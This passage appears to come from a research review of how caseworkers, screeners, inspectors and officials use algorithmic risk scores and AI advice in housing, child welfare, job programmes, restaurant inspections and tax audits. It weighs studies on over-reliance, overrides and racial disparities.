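| AI: you care more about life expectancy | 56% | 45% |
| AI: you care more about dependents | 40% | 42% |
| Psychologists: you care more about life expectancy | not tested | 60% |
| Psychologists: you care more about dependents | not tested | 42% |

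The AI's statement about life expectancy moved choices in the expected direction both times, but neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.056 and p = 0.15), even on one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach. The statement about dependents had no clear effect. Only the psychologists' statement about life expectancy had a clear effect (p < 0.001).

Some participants in the second experiment also had to say immediately whether they agreed with the AI's statement. Those who disagreed tended to choose against it, more likely because they already held the opposite view than because the statement provoked a backlash.

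Chan and colleagues find some evidence that random feedback can influence moral choices. That evidence is weak for feedback from an AI. Together with the St. Louis results, it suggests that showing people numbers about outcomes may change their priorities more than a machine's description of their character does, although the two studies differ in almost every other way.

People may be open to influence here because many are already unsure. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) cites several experiments in which people often hesitated and disagreed over kidney allocation, even under controlled conditions, and compares human answers with those of large language models. In a Penn State University article about the research, also titled *Who gets the kidney?*, Fetzer (2026) reports that the chatbots prioritized very different patient attributes than people did and showed little indecision. An undecided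 person who consulted a chatbot could therefore get a confident answer based on priorities they don't share. The human answers came from earlier studies, so the comparison does not show whether anyone would follow such advice.

### Los Angeles policymakers on AI matching

In Los Angeles, more than 75,000 people were homeless in early 2024, and most of the system's 22,266 permanent housing units were occupied. The city has long used a 35-question survey that scores each person's vulnerability from 0 to 17. Staff once ranked people for housing by that score. After evidence emerged that White clients tended to score higher than others and that the survey measured vulnerability poorly, the housing authority began using the score only to help decide who is eligible.

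For *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people who influence how scarce housing is allocated. The interviewees were shown a proposed AI system that assigns each client to a queue for permanent housing with support, short-term rental help, or services alone. Its designers estimate that it would help about 300 more people leave homelessness if the staff who match people to housing always followed it, but nearly all the interviewees wanted a human to keep the final say.

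All but one of the 13 interviewees thought AI could help somewhat, mainly by saving overworked staff time and reducing human bias. Their views may be somewhat too favorable, since an AI researcher interviewed them and presented the system's projected gains. One interviewee warned that staff who work fast and under stress may treat the output as "a suggestion or a preference that becomes a rule". Staff would then still formally make the final decision, but would mostly follow the system's recommendation.

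The interviewees disagreed about what the system should aim for. One version gave supportive housing to racial groups at equal rates, and another equalised the rates at which the groups left homelessness. One policymaker preferred the first, because predictions of success would reflect past decisions about who got help. Another objected that not everybody needs supportive housing. A caseworker in Los Angeles might therefore override the system because she knows something about the client or because she rejects the system's goal, and a log of overrides would not show which.

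There are also good reasons to doubt the estimates. Interviewees described the records as messy and often inaccurate. Some suspected that clients or case managers exaggerated survey answers to improve the chance of housing. The database records that someone has a disability but not necessarily whether it is a missing leg or schizophrenia, though a caseworker may know. One policymaker added that staff tick a box when a person is housed but seldom find out whether the placement worked, which is the information most needed to estimate the benefit of housing.

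### What a strict ranking does when places are few

Even a perfectly accurate ranking that everyone follows can divide people in ways its designers did not intend. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares a strict ranking, which serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next, with a weighted rule, which reserves a share of the places for each category.

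They applied both rules to the shelter population of a large North American city, with families ranked above single adults and enough housing for 5% of people. Neither rule uses refugee status, but refugees were more likely to be in families. Under the strict ranking, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of non-refugees would get housing. An official might consider this gap of about one percentage point negligible, but it gives refugees a 26% better chance than non-refugees. Reserving 70% of the places for families and 30% for single adults halves that advantage to 13%.

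Moon and Guha argue that such relative gaps can become arbitrarily large as resources run short. Their own formulas put a limit on this. While there is too little housing even for all the families, a group's chance is

chance of housing = share of the group who are in families × places / number of people in families

Halving the supply again would halve everyone's chances, but refugees' chances would still be 26% higher, because the number of places cancels out when one group's chance is divided by another's. The ratio becomes extreme only if one group is almost absent from the top category. When places are scarce, differences in how much of each group is in that category lead to differences in their chances of housing, and the size of those differences depends on which category is chosen.

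This complicates the case for making staff follow a ranking more faithfully. A caseworker who sometimes houses a single adult ahead of a family makes the system less predictable, but she also gives some chance of housing to people who would have none under the ranking. A weighted rule or a lottery could give them that chance openly, without making it depend on which caseworker they meet.

### What the public considers fair

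Surveys give conflicting impressions of whether people would accept allocation by algorithm. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, asked a nationally representative sample of American parents how schools should share out scarce tutoring. Parents rated a predictive algorithm fairer than a school counsellor's judgment, parents' requests, fixed administrative rules or a lottery, and they rated the lottery especially low. But Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, found that strong majorities in six countries preferred a human decision-maker across ten scenarios, most of which involved serious risks.

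The results may differ because the stakes and the alternatives differ. Losing a tutoring place is less serious than most of the risks in the six-country survey, and a parent who has seen pushy families get their way may welcome an impersonal method. Neither result directly measures support for an algorithm that advises a caseworker. After the parents read that the algorithm was biased against disadvantaged students, most of those who had rated it as fairer opposed its use, and opposition was strongest among parents with low incomes or little education.

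## Child welfare screeners and a risk score

Child welfare agencies allocate investigations, which, unlike housing, most families would rather avoid, though some children badly need them. When someone calls a hotline to report that a child may be at risk, a screener decides whether to send an investigator to the home. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, receives about 15,000 reports a year, or roughly 40 a day, according to an interview in Statecraft.

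The county must investigate every report of abuse as state law defines it, including physical and sexual abuse. About four reports in five describe a risk of harm, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. Staff may investigate these reports ("screen in") or close them ("screen out"). They investigate about 45% of them, probably as many as the county has investigators for. An unnecessary investigation can traumatise a family, and failing to investigate can leave a child in danger. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) adds that screeners don't learn what happened to the families afterwards, so they have little chance to improve.

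### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Before August 2016, screeners relied on their own judgment. They could look a family up in the county's linked records, but these contain hundreds of items, and screeners had little guidance on how to weigh them. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses the records into one score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest). It uses information about everybody connected with the report, including past referrals, court and jail records, contact with other county services, and the child's birth record, but it doesn't use race.

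For each child, the current version predicts the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. The first version, used until November 2018, also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score more loosely, as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". Removal is an imperfect measure of harm because some harmed children never come to a court's attention, and because whether a court orders a removal depends partly on what the county does.

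The screener sees only the highest score among the children in the household. In the first version, a removal score of 18 or more for any child made the report a "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor could override this by documenting the reasons. Today, a score above 17 in a household with a child aged 16 or under brings up a "High Risk Protocol" message without a number. The report is then investigated unless a supervisor explicitly approves closing it. If the score is below 11 and no child is under 12, a "Low Risk Protocol" message recommends closing the report, but staff can investigate without special approval. Investigators don't see the score.

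### What screeners did with faulty scores

For more than a year after the launch, a technical fault gave the tool some wrong inputs. Database queries returned zeros where the records contained real entries, so the calculation could leave out a parent's history. Most scores were still correct or nearly so, but some were many points off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores for 11,802 referrals on which staff had a real choice and compared them with the scores shown on the screen.

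Screeners took the tool into account. After its launch, they investigated the same overall share of reports, but more high-risk families and fewer low-risk ones. Among families whose correct score called for a mandatory screen-in, the share screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners did not follow the displayed score blindly either. They investigated 66% of the families labelled as mandatory to investigate, even though closing such a report required a supervisor's approval. When the label appeared only because of the fault, they investigated 57%. The difference was larger for scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Scores that were too high made little difference except in the top band.

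De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to other information helped. Screeners still had the details of the call, and they could open the county's records, which showed the correct history even when the tool had counted it as zero. They had learned to read those records before the tool existed. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to check the records.

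Screeners could have produced these results without noticing that any score was wrong. Even a screener who never looked at the score would have produced much the same pattern, because a family whose score was too low had a worse history than the score implied. Among families who should have had the mandatory label, the investigation rate was about the same whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. If the score mattered so little for these families, it is unclear why their investigation rate rose when the tool was introduced. Perhaps using the tool prompted staff to read the records more carefully.

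The corrected scores are also imperfect, because De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated them later, from records that could have changed in the meantime, such as who was listed as the alleged perpetrator. If investigations led to some of those changes, the original scores of investigated families would be more likely to look too low. The researchers think such changes had less effect than the database fault.

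The 57% is not evidence of over-reliance either, because a wrong score here is one that differs from what the model should have produced, and a family with a correct score of 17 may still need a visit. The best evidence that the screeners chose well comes from the investigators, who did not see the scores. In the 11-to-15 band, the investigators opened a case for services for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. But they could have been responding to the same records as the screeners.

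This protection may weaken as experienced staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 study of hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had made screening decisions before the tool was introduced. Senior workers were also far more likely to investigate, even at the same score, so the difference may partly reflect their greater caution.

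### How screeners judge the score

Two papers by the same ten researchers describe how screeners think about the tool. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) found that how much workers relied on the tool depended on what they knew about the case beyond the data, what they believed the tool could and couldn't do, organisational pressures and incentives, and their awareness that the tool wasn't predicting what they were trying to decide.

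*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from watching and interviewing nine caseworkers and four supervisors in 2021. One family had a score of 20, partly because it had used public mental health services more than 50 times. The caseworker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would achieve nothing. In another case, the tool advised closing a report that a mother was withholding her daughter's mental health medicine. The caseworker chose to investigate because the allegation was serious and someone had made it before.

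Workers believed that the tool overestimated risk for families who depended on public services and underestimated it for those who could pay for private therapists, whose visits don't appear in county records. They also discounted old information. A worker quoted in a GroupLens blog post (2022) about the study said that someone's prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". These are plausible uses of private information, but the interviews can't show how often such corrections were right. A worker who dismisses an old conviction may be discarding either irrelevant information or a useful warning.

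Organisational pressure is harder to see in individual cases. One supervisor said staff decided using real information rather than numbers. But supervisors make the final decision, and a caseworker who disagreed with the process complained of "very limited power". If a caseworker recommends closing a flagged report and the supervisor refuses, the final decision matches the score even though the caseworker rejected the score.

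### The racial gap

Cheng and colleagues also compared the screeners' decisions with a hypothetical rule that investigated every family with a score of 15 or more and closed every other report. In their first analysis, the investigation rate was 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children under this rule, and 9 points higher under the screeners' actual decisions. After the county gave them better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in an *Extended Analysis* of the paper.

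| Corrected data | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Rule: every score of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Rule: only "mandatory" reports | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The gap was much smaller under the workers' decisions than under either rule. But it had been almost as small before the tool arrived, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the workers may have continued to decide much as they always had.

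The 17.9-point figure probably also overstates the effect of automation. Cheng and colleagues chose the cut-off of 15 partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as the workers actually ordered. In the corrected data, it would lead to investigations of about 59% of these children, compared with about 47% under the workers' decisions. A stricter cut-off would reduce the number of investigations and, judging by the original data, the gap. Even the rule that covers only mandatory reports has a wider gap than the workers' decisions, so the direction of the finding looks sound.

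Workers narrowed the racial gap while overruling the tool in both directions. In the original data, they closed reports that would have been investigated under the 15-point rule for 22% of all Black children and 18% of all white children. They investigated reports that would have been closed under the rule for 13% of Black children and about 19% of white children. (The paper prints 29.5% for the last figure, which doesn't fit its own totals.) Several workers said they never considered race. Others said they allowed for bias among the people who report families. The researchers had shown them figures on racial disparities before asking about fairness, which may have shaped the answers.

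### Does a smaller gap mean better decisions?

A smaller racial gap in investigation rates can come from worse decisions. If Black children in the county are more often in danger, perhaps because their families are poorer, equal rates could leave more of them unprotected. Screeners could also close the gap by choosing families at random. Cheng and colleagues accept that greater need could justify a higher investigation rate, and that more research is needed to separate justified from unjustified differences.

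In the accuracy test, a decision to investigate counted as right if a court removed the child within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months. A decision to close the report counted as right if neither happened. In the original data, the 15-point rule was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the rule was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate.

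In response to the objection, the researchers argue that this measure judges screeners on predicting events over two years, when they were looking for immediate danger, such as an empty fridge or a parent on drugs. The screeners also didn't regard a second report as proof of harm. In one case the researchers observed, a divorced couple had reported each other three times, and every report was unsubstantiated.

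The reply is a convincing criticism of the measure, which counts an investigation as a mistake if it gets a family help in time to prevent both a removal and another report. But the reply doesn't show that the workers were good at finding immediate danger. The disparity study therefore shows that automation would probably have widened the racial gap, but not which children the county should have investigated.

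Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with full automation "purely theoretical", because the county never intended to remove people from the decision. Two of the three authors helped develop the tool. The team compared 79,725 referrals from before and after the tool was introduced and estimated that it narrowed the racial gap in investigations by about 3 percentage points, from about 11. Most of the change was among high-risk referrals, which are now investigated by default.

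The tool could narrow the gap between Black and white families in practice, even though its scores would widen it if screeners always followed them. Before the launch, screeners investigated Black families more often than white families with the same score. A default that applies to everyone with a high score can reduce that difference. But if screeners follow the score too closely, the larger number of high-scoring Black families will outweigh the reduction.

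Rittenhouse and colleagues report that both kinds of error fell for both groups. But they define the errors by later removals, which depend partly on whether the county investigates. Their estimate for investigations also assumes that nothing else changed the racial gap at the same time. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' summary of a Stanford evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), shows how much else could change. After the launch, the share of investigations that led to an open case fell by 20% for reports on which staff had discretion and by 18.4% for abuse reports, although the tool played no part in decisions to investigate the abuse reports.

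### A randomised trial in Colorado

A trial can deal with that problem by making the score available for some families and not for others. For *Better Together?* (2025, revised February 2026), Grimon and Mills ran a trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and had to decide unanimously whether to investigate.

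The Colorado tool also produced a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years. Its AUC was 0.76, about as good as the better readmission models. It relied mainly on the family's history with child welfare services and did not use the new allegation. Workers could look up nearly all the information behind the score themselves. They did not have to consult the score, and no score triggered a default decision.

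A computer assigned each household to one of two groups. When a team looked up a household in the first group, the screen showed the score. For households in the second group, the team worked as usual without a score. A household stayed in its group if somebody reported it again. Meeting notes show that workers looked at available scores in at least 73% of decisions.

The share of children whose families they investigated stayed at about 30%. Grimon and Mills linked the reports to statewide hospital records to see whether the children fared better.

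| Hospital outcome, from 30 days after the report | Without the score | Change with the score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined index of harm, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (21% fewer) | 0.068 |
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admissions per child | 0.543 | −0.069 (13% fewer) | 0.112 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol per child | 0.079 | −0.034 (44% fewer) | 0.063 |
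| Children in the worst 1% of the harm index | 1.5% | −0.9 points (60% fewer) | 0.004 |

The fall in harm is encouraging but not yet firmly established. All six measures in the index improved, but none of the changes was statistically significant by itself at the 5% level. Grimon and Mills registered the six measures in advance, though not the index or the analysis of the worst 1%. They found no clear effect on repeat reports or removals, but the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

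### Attention instead of obedience

The workers didn't improve their choices by investigating the families with the highest scores. Without the tool, a child's score had almost no relation to the chance of an investigation, and this changed little when workers could see the score. Grimon and Mills point out that the new allegation often legally determines whether workers must investigate, and that many high-scoring children had recently had an investigation. An earlier draft reported that the tool made workers slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. That result came from 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where nobody used the tool, and the current version excludes those children.

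With the score available, workers seemed to choose better which families to investigate among those with similar scores. Children whose reports they closed suffered less later harm, by 0.06 standard deviations, than when the score was unavailable. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the group without scores. The visited children appear to have been worse off when investigators arrived, which is consistent with better selection.

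The meeting notes suggest how this could have happened. When the score was available, notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to include words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could consider what had changed. They chose the lists of words themselves, and the differences are small, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. The trial also can't establish whether the particular number mattered or whether seeing any score would have reminded workers to think about history.

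Replacing a safe child with an endangered one on the list of investigations lowers average harm only if the investigation prevents some of it. About 70% of the children had their reports closed, and their average harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the tool. Random assignment means that the other 30% must have started with about 0.14 more potential harm than the children investigated without the tool. For average harm among all children to fall by 0.05, investigations with the tool must have prevented about 0.17 more harm per child than those without it. That is over a third of the difference in harm between children removed to foster care and other children in the trial, which is a lot to expect from sending the same number of investigators to different homes. The estimates are imprecise, and the true effects could be much smaller.

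Grimon and Mills also asked whether workers should have followed the score more closely. They simulated a rule of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the rule. Workers using the tool did better in most versions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Making investigation compulsory above a threshold score would also have helped little. Among children with a score of 20 whose reports workers closed, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and about 0.1 above average with it. With the tool, workers seem to have already found many of the children whom a threshold would have caught.

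The evidence on race is weaker. Among children with below-average scores, the investigation rate without the tool was 60 percentage points higher for Black children than for others, and with the tool the gap disappeared. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had little more than 20. Differences in hospital harm between advantaged and disadvantaged groups also appeared to shrink. Allegheny County's summary lists that result as statistically significant, but Grimon and Mills have since traced the significance to a software error and now describe the reductions as statistically indistinguishable from zero.

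### A second trial

In a newer trial, people responded more directly to the score. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, gave supervisors in Northampton County a risk score for a random subset of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. These supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny rather than screening calls. When they had the score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services to them, while decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Racial disparities did not appear to widen.

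Later reports of maltreatment also fell. The supervisors may have protected more children, but some of the fall may have resulted from the extra foster care placements, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the first report.

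## Job counsellors, inspectors and tax officials

In Allegheny County, staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a high-scoring report, but many public employees can ignore a computed ranking without asking anyone. Three field studies show how job counsellors in Switzerland, restaurant inspectors in an American city and tax inspectors in Senegal used that freedom. All three groups favoured their own choices, but the studies differ on whether that led to worse results.

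### Job counsellors in Switzerland

Swiss job counsellors decide which of their clients go on a labour market programme, such as a language course, computer training or a subsidised temporary job. A client who refuses can lose benefits. Earlier research suggested that counsellors chose programmes no better than a random draw, so the Swiss government backed a trial of statistical advice. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes the trial.

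The researchers used records of about 460,000 earlier jobseekers to predict how many months of stable work a client would have in the next 12 months under each type of programme. A job counted as stable if it lasted at least three months. For one client, the predictions looked like this:

| Option | Expected months of stable work |
|---|---|
| No programme for now | 6.7 |
| Computer skills training | 6.1 |
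| Further training in the client's occupation | 5.7 |
| Language skills training | 4.1 |
| Subsidised employment programme | 3.0 |
| Job search and personality courses | 2.7 |

Green marked the statistically best options, in this case the first two. The researchers advised counsellors to choose one of these, with a slight preference for the highest number, but the counsellors kept full discretion.

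The trial ran in 21 employment offices in the second half of 2005. A random draw gave 146 counsellors access to the predictions and left 137 without it. The researchers calculated predictions for both groups' clients, so they could see how often counsellors without access still chose the recommended option.

Counsellors with access to the tool gave 12% of their clients the top-ranked option within 90 days, and 29% an option from the best set. The percentages were the same for counsellors without access. These figures exclude Geneva, where hardly anyone opened the tool. With six to eight options per client, picking at random would match the top one 12% to 17% of the time.

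Counsellors looked at the predictions for only 37% of the clients for whom they were available, and 21 counsellors never looked at any. To find out whether the advice mattered when somebody did look at it, Behncke and colleagues used random assignment to estimate

effect of viewing = difference in agreement between the two groups / share of clients whose predictions were viewed

This assumes that predictions nobody opened had no effect. If access had raised agreement by 1 percentage point overall, viewing would have raised it by nearly 3. The estimates for the top-ranked option ranged from 0 to −3 percentage points, and none was statistically significant for the offices as a whole. Viewing had no clear effect on clients' employment either.

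The counsellors therefore barely relied on the tool, but the trial can't show whether they should have relied on it more. The advice changed too few decisions to show whether the recommended programmes would have helped clients find work sooner. The predictions may also have been biased, because they came from comparing past participants whom counsellors had not assigned to programmes at random.

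### Restaurant inspectors in an American city

A preliminary draft by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022), *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, reports a pilot in a large city's inspections department in February and March 2016. Inspectors had to visit every restaurant in their area twice a year but reached only 40% of them. The department's main aim was to find the restaurants that posed the greatest risk to public health. It gave minor violations such as building defects 1 point, critical violations 2 points, and risks of food-borne illness, such as poor refrigeration, 5 points.

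Every two weeks, each inspector ranked restaurants in the order they intended to visit them. The city's data team then added the top picks of two algorithms. One ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. The other, a model made of many decision trees, also used reviews and other data from the website Yelp. Inspectors received the combined list in random order and were asked to work down it. They knew the data team had added restaurants likely to have violations, but the department did not tell them that an algorithm had chosen these.

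The results for restaurants that only one method ranked in its top 20 were as follows.

| Picked only by | Restaurants | Share visited | Average violation points found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Average of past violations | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Model with Yelp data | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |

The restaurants the algorithms picked had about 5 more violation points than those the inspectors picked, equivalent to one more serious violation per restaurant. The Yelp data added almost nothing, although the pilot was too small to rule out a difference of 4 points either way between the two algorithms.

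Inspectors were half as likely to visit an algorithm's pick as one of their own, but the resulting loss was moderate. The roughly 227 visits in the table found an average of 8.0 points. If the restaurants they skipped resembled the ones they visited, the same number of visits in the list's random order would have found about 8.8, and visiting all the algorithms' picks first would have found about 11.3. The inspectors' own picks alone averaged 6.8 points, so they achieved about three fifths of the improvement they would have gained by following the list's order. Even an inspector who followed that order would have missed much of the algorithms' potential, because most of the restaurants on the list were the inspectors' own choices.

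Glaeser and colleagues conclude that the better predictions did not lead to better decisions. In a summary of the version published in 2024, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues write that the improvements did not fully carry over to decisions, a conclusion that fits these figures better.

Inspectors in the pilot visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, and nobody knows how clean the others were. If inspectors visited an algorithm's pick only when they already suspected violations there, the table overstates how well the algorithms performed. Glaeser and colleagues found no sign that inspectors had concentrated on the highest-ranked picks, but inspectors' suspicions may not have matched the algorithm's ranking. Past violations may also partly reflect how strict the previous inspector was.

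### Tax audits in Senegal

Until 2018, tax inspectors in Senegal chose which firms to audit. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which about half of the audits in participating offices were selected by risk score and most of the rest by inspectors.

The score adds up warning signs from four years of tax declarations. Some are discrepancies between what a firm declares and what others report about it. A firm might declare sales of 100 million francs when customs records and government contracts imply 150 million. Others are anomalies, such as a profit margin far below that of similar firms. The researchers gave discrepancies more weight, since a low margin may only mean that a firm is badly run. They set the weights by judgment instead of machine learning because they wanted inspectors to understand the score and had few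 digital records of past audits to train a model on.

The head of the tax authority urged inspectors to work in a set order through both the cases they had chosen and those they had not, which their spreadsheets labelled "New methods". Inspectors could still decide which audits to start and how thoroughly to carry them out.

The newer paper *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits. These audits detected 47% less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

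The results have changed considerably since the 2022 draft, which used partial data and found similar evasion in both kinds of audit. An earlier abstract of the newer paper, also by Bachas and colleagues, put the shortfall at 89%. That figure was probably the same result with the comparison reversed. If inspectors' cases yield 89% more than the algorithm's, the algorithm's cases yield 47% less than the inspectors' (1/1.89 = 0.53). The 47% figure also appears in Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues' *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (2026), whose calculations World Bank staff checked.

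Firm size could account for much of the shortfall. In the 2022 draft, the firms that the tax authority chose declared 53% more turnover than those the algorithm chose. If both groups evaded tax at the same rate, the algorithm's cases would yield about 35% less for this reason alone. The score measured how suspicious a firm looked but not how much money was at stake, and low declared turnover counted as a warning sign.

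It is harder to rule out that inspectors put less effort into cases they had not chosen. They knew which cases these were, and an audit records only the evasion that the inspector finds. A half-hearted audit of a dishonest firm can look the same in the data as a thorough audit of an honest one. The researchers could have separated these explanations by not telling inspectors who had chosen each case.

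IGC, an economic research centre, describes implementation as the main bottleneck in Senegal. That would be a good reason to press inspectors to carry out more of the algorithm's audits if those audits were as productive as the inspectors' own. But if inspectors skipped them because they expected to find less, making them do more of these audits would cost the government money. Bachas and colleagues attribute the results to inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. They estimate that a machine-learning algorithm would have increased detected evasion only moderately.

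### Did the officials know something?

Officials may depart from a ranking because they have private information, find another choice more convenient, have a different aim, act out of habit, or gain nothing by following it. The three studies can test some of these explanations better than others.

| Explanation | Swiss counsellors | City inspectors | Senegalese tax inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | Only indirectly | Partly, from violations found | Partly, by comparing firms with and without outside data |
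| Convenience | No | Yes, for travel distance | Partly, by giving inspectors prepared data |
| Different aims | Only from a separate survey | Yes, for several other aims | Partly, from firm size |
| Habit | No | Only suggestive evidence | No |
| No reward for following | No | No | No |

Public managers often defend discretion by saying that their staff have private information. One manager told Glaeser and colleagues that restaurants near a baseball stadium may need more inspections as the season approaches, a pattern that software might miss. But inspectors in the pilot found fewer violations at the restaurants they picked themselves, which suggests they did not use such knowledge well.

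The Swiss counsellors also knew things that the records left out, such as a client's motivation or the waiting list for a local course. If they had weighed this knowledge against the predictions, they would have rejected some predictions and accepted others, and their decisions should have matched the predictions at least slightly more often than those of counsellors who never saw them. The match was no better, so private information is unlikely to be the main explanation.

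The case for private information is strongest in Senegal. In the 2022 draft, the score was better than the inspectors at choosing firms where an audit would uncover evasion, but only among firms with outside data such as customs records, which existed for only about 28% of taxpayers. Among the other firms, the inspectors chose better. This pattern would not have appeared if inspectors had neglected all the "New methods" cases equally. However, they may have put more effort into cases with good data, and the draft's results were preliminary.

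A newer experiment suggests that the value of officials' knowledge depends on the task. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) studied a property tax census in Dakar, Senegal. They varied how far the tax authority relied on officials or an algorithm to value properties, and compared the results with valuations by real estate assessors. They attribute the gaps in performance to officials' limited knowledge, not to collusion with owners. A plausible reason for the contrast with the audits is that much of what determines a building's value is visible and easy to record, while a firm that evades tax tries to keep the evidence out of the records. The Dakar experiment is evidence about whether officials or the algorithm valued properties more accurately, but not about how officials respond to advice, because the algorithm replaced their judgment.

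### Convenience and competing aims

The city's inspectors most often cited travel distance as their reason for departing from their lists. Glaeser and colleagues checked this by comparing the distance to the next restaurant an inspector visited with the distance to the nearest restaurant that the algorithm had picked and the inspector had skipped. The skipped restaurant was often closer, which makes distance a weak explanation. However, the test considers only one trip at a time, and an inspector who plans to spend the afternoon on one street may sensibly pass up a slightly closer restaurant in the opposite direction.

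In Senegal, the researchers tested whether inspectors avoided cases that took more work to prepare. For randomly selected desk audits, which inspectors do from the office, they supplied either the firm's data in a readable file or the firm's three main warning signs. According to the 2022 draft, this help made inspectors more likely to start an audit but did not lead them to find more evasion. In an earlier summary of the results, Brockmeyer also reported that the algorithm's audits took less time and fewer staff. Inspectors who only wanted less work should have preferred the algorithm's audits, unless those audits were short because inspectors gave up early.

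Officials may also believe a prediction but reject the goal behind it, as some people did when allocating housing. Behncke and colleagues cite a survey that asked Swiss counsellors about their main goal for low-skilled clients. About 40% chose improving the client's personal situation, 35% a lasting return to work and 25% a quick one. Swiss law gives a quick return much more weight and does not count the client's wellbeing.

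The tool's 12-month horizon made this conflict worse. A client who completes a six-month employment programme has at most six months left to hold an ordinary job, which counts against the programme in the tool's prediction. A counsellor who thinks the programme will help the client keep a job for years could accept the forecast and still ignore the advice. But the survey was separate from the trial, so it can't show whether counsellors with other goals were the ones who ignored the tool.

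Glaeser and colleagues tested whether several other aims could justify the inspectors' choices. The restaurants inspectors chose had last been inspected an average of 181 days earlier, compared with 165 and 153 days for the two algorithms' choices, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The inspectors' choices did not lead to more serious violations being found than the algorithms' choices did, and they did not clearly favor popular restaurants. In the published version, Kim and colleagues conclude that inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to pursue other objectives, without improving outcomes.

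An accurate prediction can fail to help officials, even when they follow it, if the model predicts something other than what they need to know. IGC describes research in an Indian state where machine learning accurately identified firms that existed only on paper, yet inspecting those firms did not necessarily lead to more enforcement. The model had learned to predict signs of fraud that did not always amount to a violation the authorities could act on.

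### Habit and rewards

The evidence on habit comes mainly from the city's inspectors. People involved in the pilot said that inspectors associated violations with chains, seafood restaurants, older businesses and cheaper ones. The restaurants the inspectors chose were indeed older, averaging 7.3 years, compared with 3.2 years for those chosen based on past violations and 1.7 years for those chosen by the model with Yelp data. The differences in the other features were small. Dislike of algorithms is a less likely explanation, since nobody had told the inspectors that an algorithm was involved, and they reportedly welcomed the idea of using data.

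Inspectors in the pilot may also have become more attached to their own choices because they were asked for them first. They had just written down where they meant to go, and could recognise those restaurants on the combined list. Glaeser and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because inspectors were used to changing their plans during the day. A comparison group that received a list without first making one would have shown whether it did.

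None of the three studies can show whether rewards would have changed officials' behaviour, because none varied the rewards. The city's inspectors had some reason to look for dirty restaurants, since a later complaint would mean extra work without extra pay, and good targeting could help their careers. The Swiss counsellors gained nothing by opening the tool. They may have seen it as a threat, because a successful trial could have led to a national system with more binding advice. Behncke and colleagues mention that a similar Canadian system was never deployed, partly because frontline staff feared for their jobs.

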